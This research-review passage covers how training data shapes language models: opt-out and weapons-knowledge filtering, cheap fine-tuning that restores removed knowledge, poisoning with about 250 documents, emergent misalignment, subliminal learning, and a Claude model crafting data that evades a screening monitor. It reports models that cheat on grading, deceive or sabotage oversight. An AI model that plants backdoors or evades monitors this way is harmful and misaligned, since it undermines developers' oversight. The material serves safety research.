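The public learns least about licensed data. The Commission's template requires only limited detail about it, on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know. Blankvoort and colleagues gave an A for usefulness to Bria AI, which reports training one of its models only on licensed data, and they note that such data requires relatively little disclosure. Their grade measures how well people can use the document to enforce their rights, not what the model can do.

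A developer could improve the records by noting which documents contain hazardous knowledge. This would require someone to examine the content, and safety would improve only if the developer acted on the results. Responsible AI Licences prohibit uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation. They give the owner a legal claim against anyone who breaks the terms, but they do not make the model less capable of the prohibited tasks.

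### The same model with and without opted-out pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how much a permission rule changes what a model learns. They trained two small language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One learned from a large collection of educational web pages, and the other from the same collection without pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. Removing those pages made the collection 8% smaller.

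| Measure | With opted-out pages | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Picking the true continuation of a *New York Times* excerpt | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| Factual questions based on *New York Times* articles | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| Share of documents in the collection that repeat a long passage from the newspaper's site | 0.354% | 0.267% |

The two models had almost the same general ability. The model trained without opted-out pages averaged slightly higher only because it scored 5.3 points higher on one test. On the other nine, it averaged about 0.3 points lower. When Fan and colleagues also removed articles from 1,158 news sites, including sites that hadn't opted out, the average was still 42.6.

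Part of the reason is that information usually exists in more than one place. The last row of the table shows that most of the overlap with the newspaper survived the filter. The researchers inspected the remaining matches and found that many were articles that other sites had republished. An opt-out applies to a website, so it doesn't cover copies elsewhere.

Medicine was an exception. When Fan and colleagues put opted-out medical pages back into the final stage of a longer training run, the model's score on one set of biomedical questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Major medical publishers had opted out, and pages from other sites apparently did not fully replace theirs. The researchers leave open whether larger models would show the same pattern. The gap could widen as more owners opt out.

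None of these tests measured harmful behaviour. But if removing opted-out pages barely changes a model's general knowledge, it is unlikely to remove a dangerous skill unless the relevant knowledge is concentrated on the blocked sites. An auditor who confirms that a developer obeyed every opt-out has some evidence that the developer respects owners, but still knows very little about the model's abilities.

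Other properties of the data do affect the trained model. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which removing duplicate documents reduced the amount of text that models memorised, and others in which the age and mix of the data affected performance, sometimes even after further training. Developers can measure such effects, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviews existing and proposed copyright rules and finds that none requires any measure of a work's influence on a model's outputs.

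### What good records make possible

Good records help people trace faults. Islam and Zaman cite an audit of C4, a public collection of web text, which found test questions among the training data and a filter that disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. The auditors could find these faults because they had the documents, and finding them from a model's answers would have been much harder.

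Records also matter in court. Contreras (2026) summarises the American copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which ended in a settlement. The court held that training a language model on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that building a general library from pirated books was not. The company's liability therefore depended on where it got its copies, not on what the model wrote. Jewitt and colleagues make a similar point about licences. A developer can show that it had permission if it has kept the licence text and notices. Otherwise, it may have to rely on fair use, which American courts decide case by case.

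The strongest argument for keeping records is that they let a developer act later. Common Crawl obeys opt-outs when it collects a page, but it keeps the page if the owner opts out afterwards. Fan and colleagues could apply the newer opt-outs because the collection included every page's web address. The developers of *Apertus* (2025) did the same before training their model. With the same addresses, a developer could find and remove a source that turned out to be full of errors or dangerous instructions. But a model already trained on those pages keeps what it learned unless the developer retrains it or finds a way to remove the knowledge from its weights.

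## Keeping a subject out of training data or removing it later

To keep a model from knowing a dangerous subject, a developer can remove the subject from the data before training or apply unlearning to the trained model. Data filtering has better experimental support and is the clearest case of a data choice limiting what a model can do, even after its weights are public.

### How a filtering pipeline works

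A pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check each one with a capable model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. It uses very little compute on most documents.

The first pass uses a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant papers. Software searches every document for these terms and keeps any that contain fewer than two. More than 91% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

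A small classifier then scores the flagged documents piece by piece and rejects any document with a piece above a threshold. The labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, and a classifier trained on them alone might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and news-style articles. They preferred losing harmless biology to missing dangerous material, so they set a low threshold, which removed about 5% of documents from the last stage of training. The whole pipeline, including building the classifier, used 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

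The developer then trains a model from scratch on the remaining documents, and ideally a second model on the unfiltered collection for comparison. The developer tests both models on the removed subject and on general abilities. The general tests are needed because a model that had learned nothing would also do badly on the removed subject.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish in a test.

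A model could beat chance on the original test without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, which presents the four answers separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

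| Training data | Multiple choice (guessing: 25%) | Answers scored separately (guessing: 25%) | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

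In the second format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In the first, they kept between 50% and 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some test-taking tricks may still have worked despite the screening, or the models may have known enough to recognise a right answer but not to produce one. Filtering did little harm to general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

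### Training the subject back in

Anyone who downloads a model can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that these models resisted more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards applied after pretraining. Earlier researchers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

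Running 10,000 training steps costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

An attacker may find the text harder to get than the computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying collections of papers cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. Filtering therefore gives some protection against people who lack the material or the skill, but little against an expert who has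 both.

### Why the filtered model can still use what it reads

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use facts supplied in a prompt. Finding an answer in a passage is a general skill that a model learns from every kind of text. A developer could not remove it without making the model useless for summarising a report or answering questions about a contract.

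A model that can search the web can fetch facts left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search engine directly, so the model might add little. This argument is strongest for facts that are easy to find and understand, and weaker for an AI agent that can gather scattered papers, combine them and explain the result to a novice. A company that hosts its model can at least filter what the search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the company could give trusted users access to a database of the removed material without training the model on it.

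### Anthropic's experiment and what developers disclose

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of finding harmful documents. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written policy and asking it to flag violations worked best on test documents written by a language model. That took too much compute for a whole pretraining collection, so they used a much smaller trained classifier, which did almost as well.

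The researchers also tried combining the two in a two-step filter. A model trained on data from this filter scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents. They found the problem only by training a model on the filtered data, because it had not shown up in the classifiers' test scores.

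With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which means two-thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. At the chosen threshold, the researchers found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or harmless science. They gave the model's size only as "medium" and did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

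Companies have published little about how they filter training data for their leading models. O'Brien and colleagues found several developers who mentioned removing harmful content, but none who explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. "Harmful content" can also mean something other than weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among its developer's safety measures, but the filtering it describes removed duplicates, personal data and sexual material. The developer leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

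### Whether the effect holds for larger models

Filtering appears to reduce a model's ability in the removed subject more as the model grows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases, which keeps the rest of a useful page.

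They measured how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute with document filtering and 1/7,000 with token filtering. Both gaps widened with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but were not noticeably worse at unrelated subjects.

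Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, found the same trend in protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. From the smallest models to the largest, predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale when the data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it didn't. Predictions for other proteins improved by about 0.23 in both cases.

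Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed at least thirty times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter one, but that compute still cost less than $80. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues count on for text.

None of these experiments used models above 7 billion parameters, except possibly Anthropic's, which didn't disclose its model's size. Leading models are far larger. The trends suggest that filtering would still reduce their knowledge of the filtered subject. However, a larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents a filter misses, or infer a missing fact from related ones the developer kept. Rathi and Radford found that an inaccurate classifier makes filtering less effective, though lowering the threshold to remove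 more text can compensate.

### Skills that overlap with ordinary work

A filter works best on specialised facts that appear in few documents. The knowledge needed to find flaws in software is harder to filter out because it overlaps with much of what programmers need to write or repair software. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this difficulty to how a model processes requests in science or programming. Harmless and hazardous requests share vocabulary and grammar, so the model processes them similarly at first and separates them mainly in its later layers.

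The protein experiment gives a measure of this overlap. Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model extra training on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap between its score on viral proteins and the unfiltered model's original score, so material the developer had never removed brought back much of the skill. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained between the two.

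A developer can also keep the subject but confine it to one part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Documents on each subject always update that subject's module, but update the rest of the model only part of the time. The developer can then switch a module off for the public and leave it on for, say, a vaccine laboratory. One training run replaces the five that separate filtered models would need. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes cutting such parts out before releasing the weights.

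Modules may also tolerate labelling mistakes better than filters do. If a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method and found that unlabelled biology text mostly updated the part of the model set aside for biology, apparently because that part had already specialised in the subject. These results don't show that a developer can separate the ability to attack software from the ability to write it. In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, the cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers and the programming module on Lisp, a language rare enough to isolate easily.

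Filtering also lets a developer decide what users can learn from a model. *Position* (2026) objects that the same methods serve censorship, and cites reports that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information. Someone who removes material from a widely used public dataset can also shape other companies' models without those companies knowing.

### How unlearning works, and how to tell hiding from removal

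The simplest form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making text on the unwanted subject less probable. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) towards a random pattern for unwanted text and keeps them as they were for other text. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. These methods use a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

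After unlearning, a model may fail every question on a subject either because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer expresses it. To tell the two apart, researchers train the model a little on the subject and measure how quickly its performance returns. Roland and colleagues trained every model in their main experiments on the same sample of about half a million tokens per subject. If an unlearned model learns the subject much faster than one that never saw it, most of the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

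In an even clearer test, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed biology. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the articles could not have taught the model the missing biology, circuit breaking must have left it in place. A company that adapts a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard accidentally.

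Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that testing a model before any further training can be very misleading. They combined filtering with suppression during pretraining, taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They compared this method with filtering alone and with filtering followed by RMU, in models of about a billion parameters. Before further training, RMU had damaged performance on medical questions the most. But after training on only 150,000 tokens of medical papers, the RMU model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Reaching that level took 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with suppression during pretraining, which is about 20 times as much as filtering alone but still only the length of some 20 books.

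These figures do not necessarily contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different models and subjects and defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical papers well, which it can partly achieve by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers to questions. Anyone claiming that a model "resists further training" therefore needs to specify what the attacker has to recover.

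The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies with the test. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured how well models predicted medical text. They found that in their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as many.

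Unlearning can still complement filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when the abstract was in the prompt, which filtering cannot achieve. A model with both safeguards withstood a wider range of attacks than a model with only one, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant passage.

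### Whether text about AI changes a model's dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. A model needs no specialised facts to be rude. In earlier experiments by others, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxic text to avoid producing it.

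In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up tendencies from what people write about AI. Many stories and research papers online describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on such text might behave like those systems when someone addresses it as an AI assistant.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with about 9% of the documents removed to exclude most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers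 intend. In one question, for example, an AI designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions that matched the artificial documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

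Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The improvement also carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model had not merely memorised answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A score of 51% does not show a preference for misbehaviour, because choosing at random would give 50%. The added stories also had no effect on the other questions.

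The benefit persisted after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with stories of badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Adding the good examples reduced average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without retraining a model from scratch.

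Tice and colleagues measured which of two described actions a small model selects. A capable agent may act differently over a long task. They also trained only one model of each kind, and their assistant training was simpler than what leading companies use.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of models that became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on the scoring of their tasks. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as agents, which suggests that good behavior in chat may not carry over to work as an agent. Training them on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad eliminated the broader misalignment.

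## How training data that passes screening can still change behaviour

The stories that Tice and colleagues added to a model's training data were openly about AI behaving well or badly, so a reader could guess what the model would learn from them. Companies that screen training data rely on such guesses. They check documents one at a time and assume that the trained model will be safe if no single document looks harmful. Several experiments since 2025 contradict this assumption, though most used small models or data that researchers made for the purpose.

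### How 250 documents can plant a trigger

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change what the trained model does. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, intended to teach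 the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, and poisoning a collection of 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 million. If 250 documents are enough regardless of size, the attack gets easier as collections grow, because there are more places to put the documents. In the earlier example of a company that had documented 99.9% of its data, the undocumented remainder would be nearly 24,000 times as long as the text that Souly and colleagues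 used.

Screening still helps against such an attack. If a screen caught 99% of the poisoned documents, the attacker would have to place about 25,000 to get 250 through. A screen might catch more than 99% here, since an ordinary quality filter could remove pages of gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave filtering to future work, so their result covers how many documents the attack needs but doesn't show that those documents would pass a screen.

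The planted behaviours were narrow. Besides gibberish, the researchers planted a switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) two finished assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their percentage of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. These results do not show that a few hundred documents could give a model a complicated hidden goal. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training, though continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor.

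The number of poisoned examples does not always determine how well an attack works. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that changes a model's attitudes, such as making it fonder of Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, which is the same percentage. So the figure of 250 is best treated as a measurement of one simple backdoor.

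### How bad car advice leads to broader misconduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes a model's behaviour broadly, emergent misalignment.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 prompts that might draw out misconduct. Wrong advice in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, and correct advice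 did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Even without a gap, a screen for violence or crime would miss a plausible but mistaken paragraph about brakes. Only someone who checked the mechanics would object to the paragraph, and they would have no reason to expect that training on it could make a model recommend robbery.

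Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad car advice without becoming broadly misaligned if researchers add a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. But broad misalignment fits the training data better and is a more stable solution, which helps explain why ordinary training produces it. Wang and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that corresponds to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

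More realistic training data had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

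In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) changed a model's behaviour using data that, unlike wrong car advice, contained nothing an expert could identify as wrong. They instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except numbers and punctuation and fine-tuned a "student" model on the result. The student, a copy of the small model GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues call this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

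Misalignment can pass from model to model in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral prompts, roughly ten times the rate in the control models. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong solutions and any that hinted at misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls.

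The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model or a closely matched one. Training a model on number sequences from a different model generally had no effect. The exception among the OpenAI models was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Putting the sequences in the student's prompt, instead of training on them, also had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the condition. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d* that makes it fonder of owls. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs shift by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*.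 Its overlap with the teacher's change is

*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. With a different base model, *J* is different and the argument fails. The theorem covers one small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. A later experiment on a small Google model also produced subliminal learning when all the weights were trained, but in most of those runs the transferred trait disappeared as training went on.

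### Data written to pass a screen

None of these researchers had to get their data past a company's actual screen. Anthropic tested something close to that in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a Claude model to produce training data that would pass a monitor much like Anthropic's production ones and still misalign a small research model. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by disguising the misaligned behaviour as fiction or role-play.

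Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the game deliberately one-sided. An outsider would not normally have a copy of the monitor to practise on, and screening is only one of Anthropic's several defences against poisoned datasets. The experiment shows that such data exists and that a capable model can find it, but not how often it turns up by accident or how many attackers could produce it. Anthropic suggests using the examples to improve future monitors. An improved monitor would then need to be tested against a new search, for the same reason that input filters need repeated red-teaming.

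### Clean data that strengthens a poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data to a poisoned dataset strengthened the poison's effect rather than diluting it. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed the small open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the combined data answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

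They found the same pattern in data that did not come from a teacher model:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists of numbers | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 bird names no longer in use | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading test | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
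| 500 images of digits, mislabelled as 7 | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. In the third row, the researchers replaced 80% of the poisoned examples with clean ones, keeping the dataset at 970 examples. The untrained model's rate on that test was 4.3%.

Longer training doesn't explain the German result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Clarke and colleagues propose a different explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to choose the task, and a test in ordinary conversation then finds nothing. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple regression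 model expresses this as

share of the trait passed on = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone pass on 3% of the trait. With 100,000 closely matched clean lists, they pass on 76%.

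The formula also fits the finding that similar clean data works best. In the cheating experiment, misalignment fell from 15.7% to 9.7% when the clean examples were general instructions, and to 6.0% when they were mathematics problems. That 6.0% was no higher than with poison alone. But the formula can't explain why Gemma, a small Google model, learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. Clarke and colleagues regard the formula as a simplified hypothesis. They also note that they used small models and poison they had constructed, and did not test pretraining.

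A company might test a dataset it has bought by fine-tuning a model on that dataset alone. If it found no change, it might conclude that the dataset was harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing it with similar data of its own.

### Why a verdict on each document is not enough

Screening assesses documents one at a time, but a model's behaviour after training depends on the whole dataset, the starting model and the training method. Changing any of these can change the outcome, even if the suspicious documents stay the same. Clarke and colleagues changed the rest of the dataset, and Cloud and colleagues changed the starting model. Clarke and colleagues also changed the training method, and when they trained Gemma with a simpler algorithm for adjusting the weights, it never answered Michael in German.

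The starting model also matters in emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

A better screen would not solve this problem. The same 5,000 number lists had no effect in one dataset and created a backdoor in another, so any fixed verdict on them would be wrong in one of the two. Nobody can point to the number that carries a preference for owls, but the results do not undermine topic filtering, which limits what facts a model knows. A company that removes virology papers can identify what it is removing.

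### Provenance controls

A document's origin may reveal an effect that its content doesn't, so Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where data and models come from. Reading a list of numbers doesn't reveal the risk, but their results give a developer good reason to rule out subliminal learning if the model that wrote the list has a different base from the new model. However, the source a developer trusts most, its own earlier model, is also among the most likely to share a base with the new one. If the earlier model was misaligned when it wrote the data, the new model could inherit the misalignment.

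Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from several sources. Removing the names from all examples reduced the rate of German answers to zero in nine versions of the German experiment, including some where the rate had been above 90%. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature was the trigger, and they have not tested the idea as a defence. Provenance controls also depend on records that are often incomplete, and they are little help with web pages that anyone can edit.

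### Tests of the trained model

Developers can also test the model's behaviour, whatever its training data looked like. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of two benign ones. The sample is small, and an audit that caught only 37% of such models would still find three out of three about 5% of the time. The sabotaging models also had not been trained to hide what they did.

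A backdoor is harder to catch because the test has to include the trigger or something like it. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, one model had a misalignment rate of 15.7% with the trigger but 4.5% with an ordinary assistant prompt, about the same as the untrained model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing in harmless data, a model can behave well on ordinary questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In GPT-4o, coding-related text in the prompt brought the misalignment back.

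Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. A developer who relied on this result would still need to repeat the tests with prompts that look like the original coding tasks, to check whether the misalignment reappears.

The test questions can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that tests for emergent misalignment typically use about fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten, and shows that models with the same overall score can misbehave in different ways. Examining the model's internals may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues' toxic-character direction sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did, but they found it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned.

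### Comparison training runs

To find out whether a dataset changes behaviour, a developer can train two otherwise identical models, one with the dataset and one without it, and compare them. Wang and colleagues used models trained on correct car-maintenance advice as their comparison, which ruled out the possibility that any fine-tuning on car maintenance would cause misalignment. Anthropic had to train a model on filtered data to discover that one of its weapons filters had failed.

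The experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that the comparison should be between training on the full mixture with and without the poisoned lists, since training on the lists alone would reveal nothing. Leaving them out of the full mixture would make the German answers disappear, provided that the test prompts mentioned Michael.

Developers can afford such runs for fine-tuning, but not a second pretraining run of a leading model. They would have to use smaller models instead, which can behave differently. When both were trained on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, Gemma answered in German up to 74% of the time, while Qwen never exceeded 4%. A company that had tested only Qwen would have badly underestimated the risk to Gemma.

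### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Data attribution looks for the training examples responsible for something a model did. One approach compares gradients, which describe how training on an example would change each of the model's weights. If a training example and a harmful answer have similar gradients, training on the example pushes the model towards that answer. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment by testing whether the gradients of insecure-code examples are similar to those of the harmful answers given by models trained on them. If they are, a developer could find the responsible data even though the code shares no words with an answer about robbing banks.

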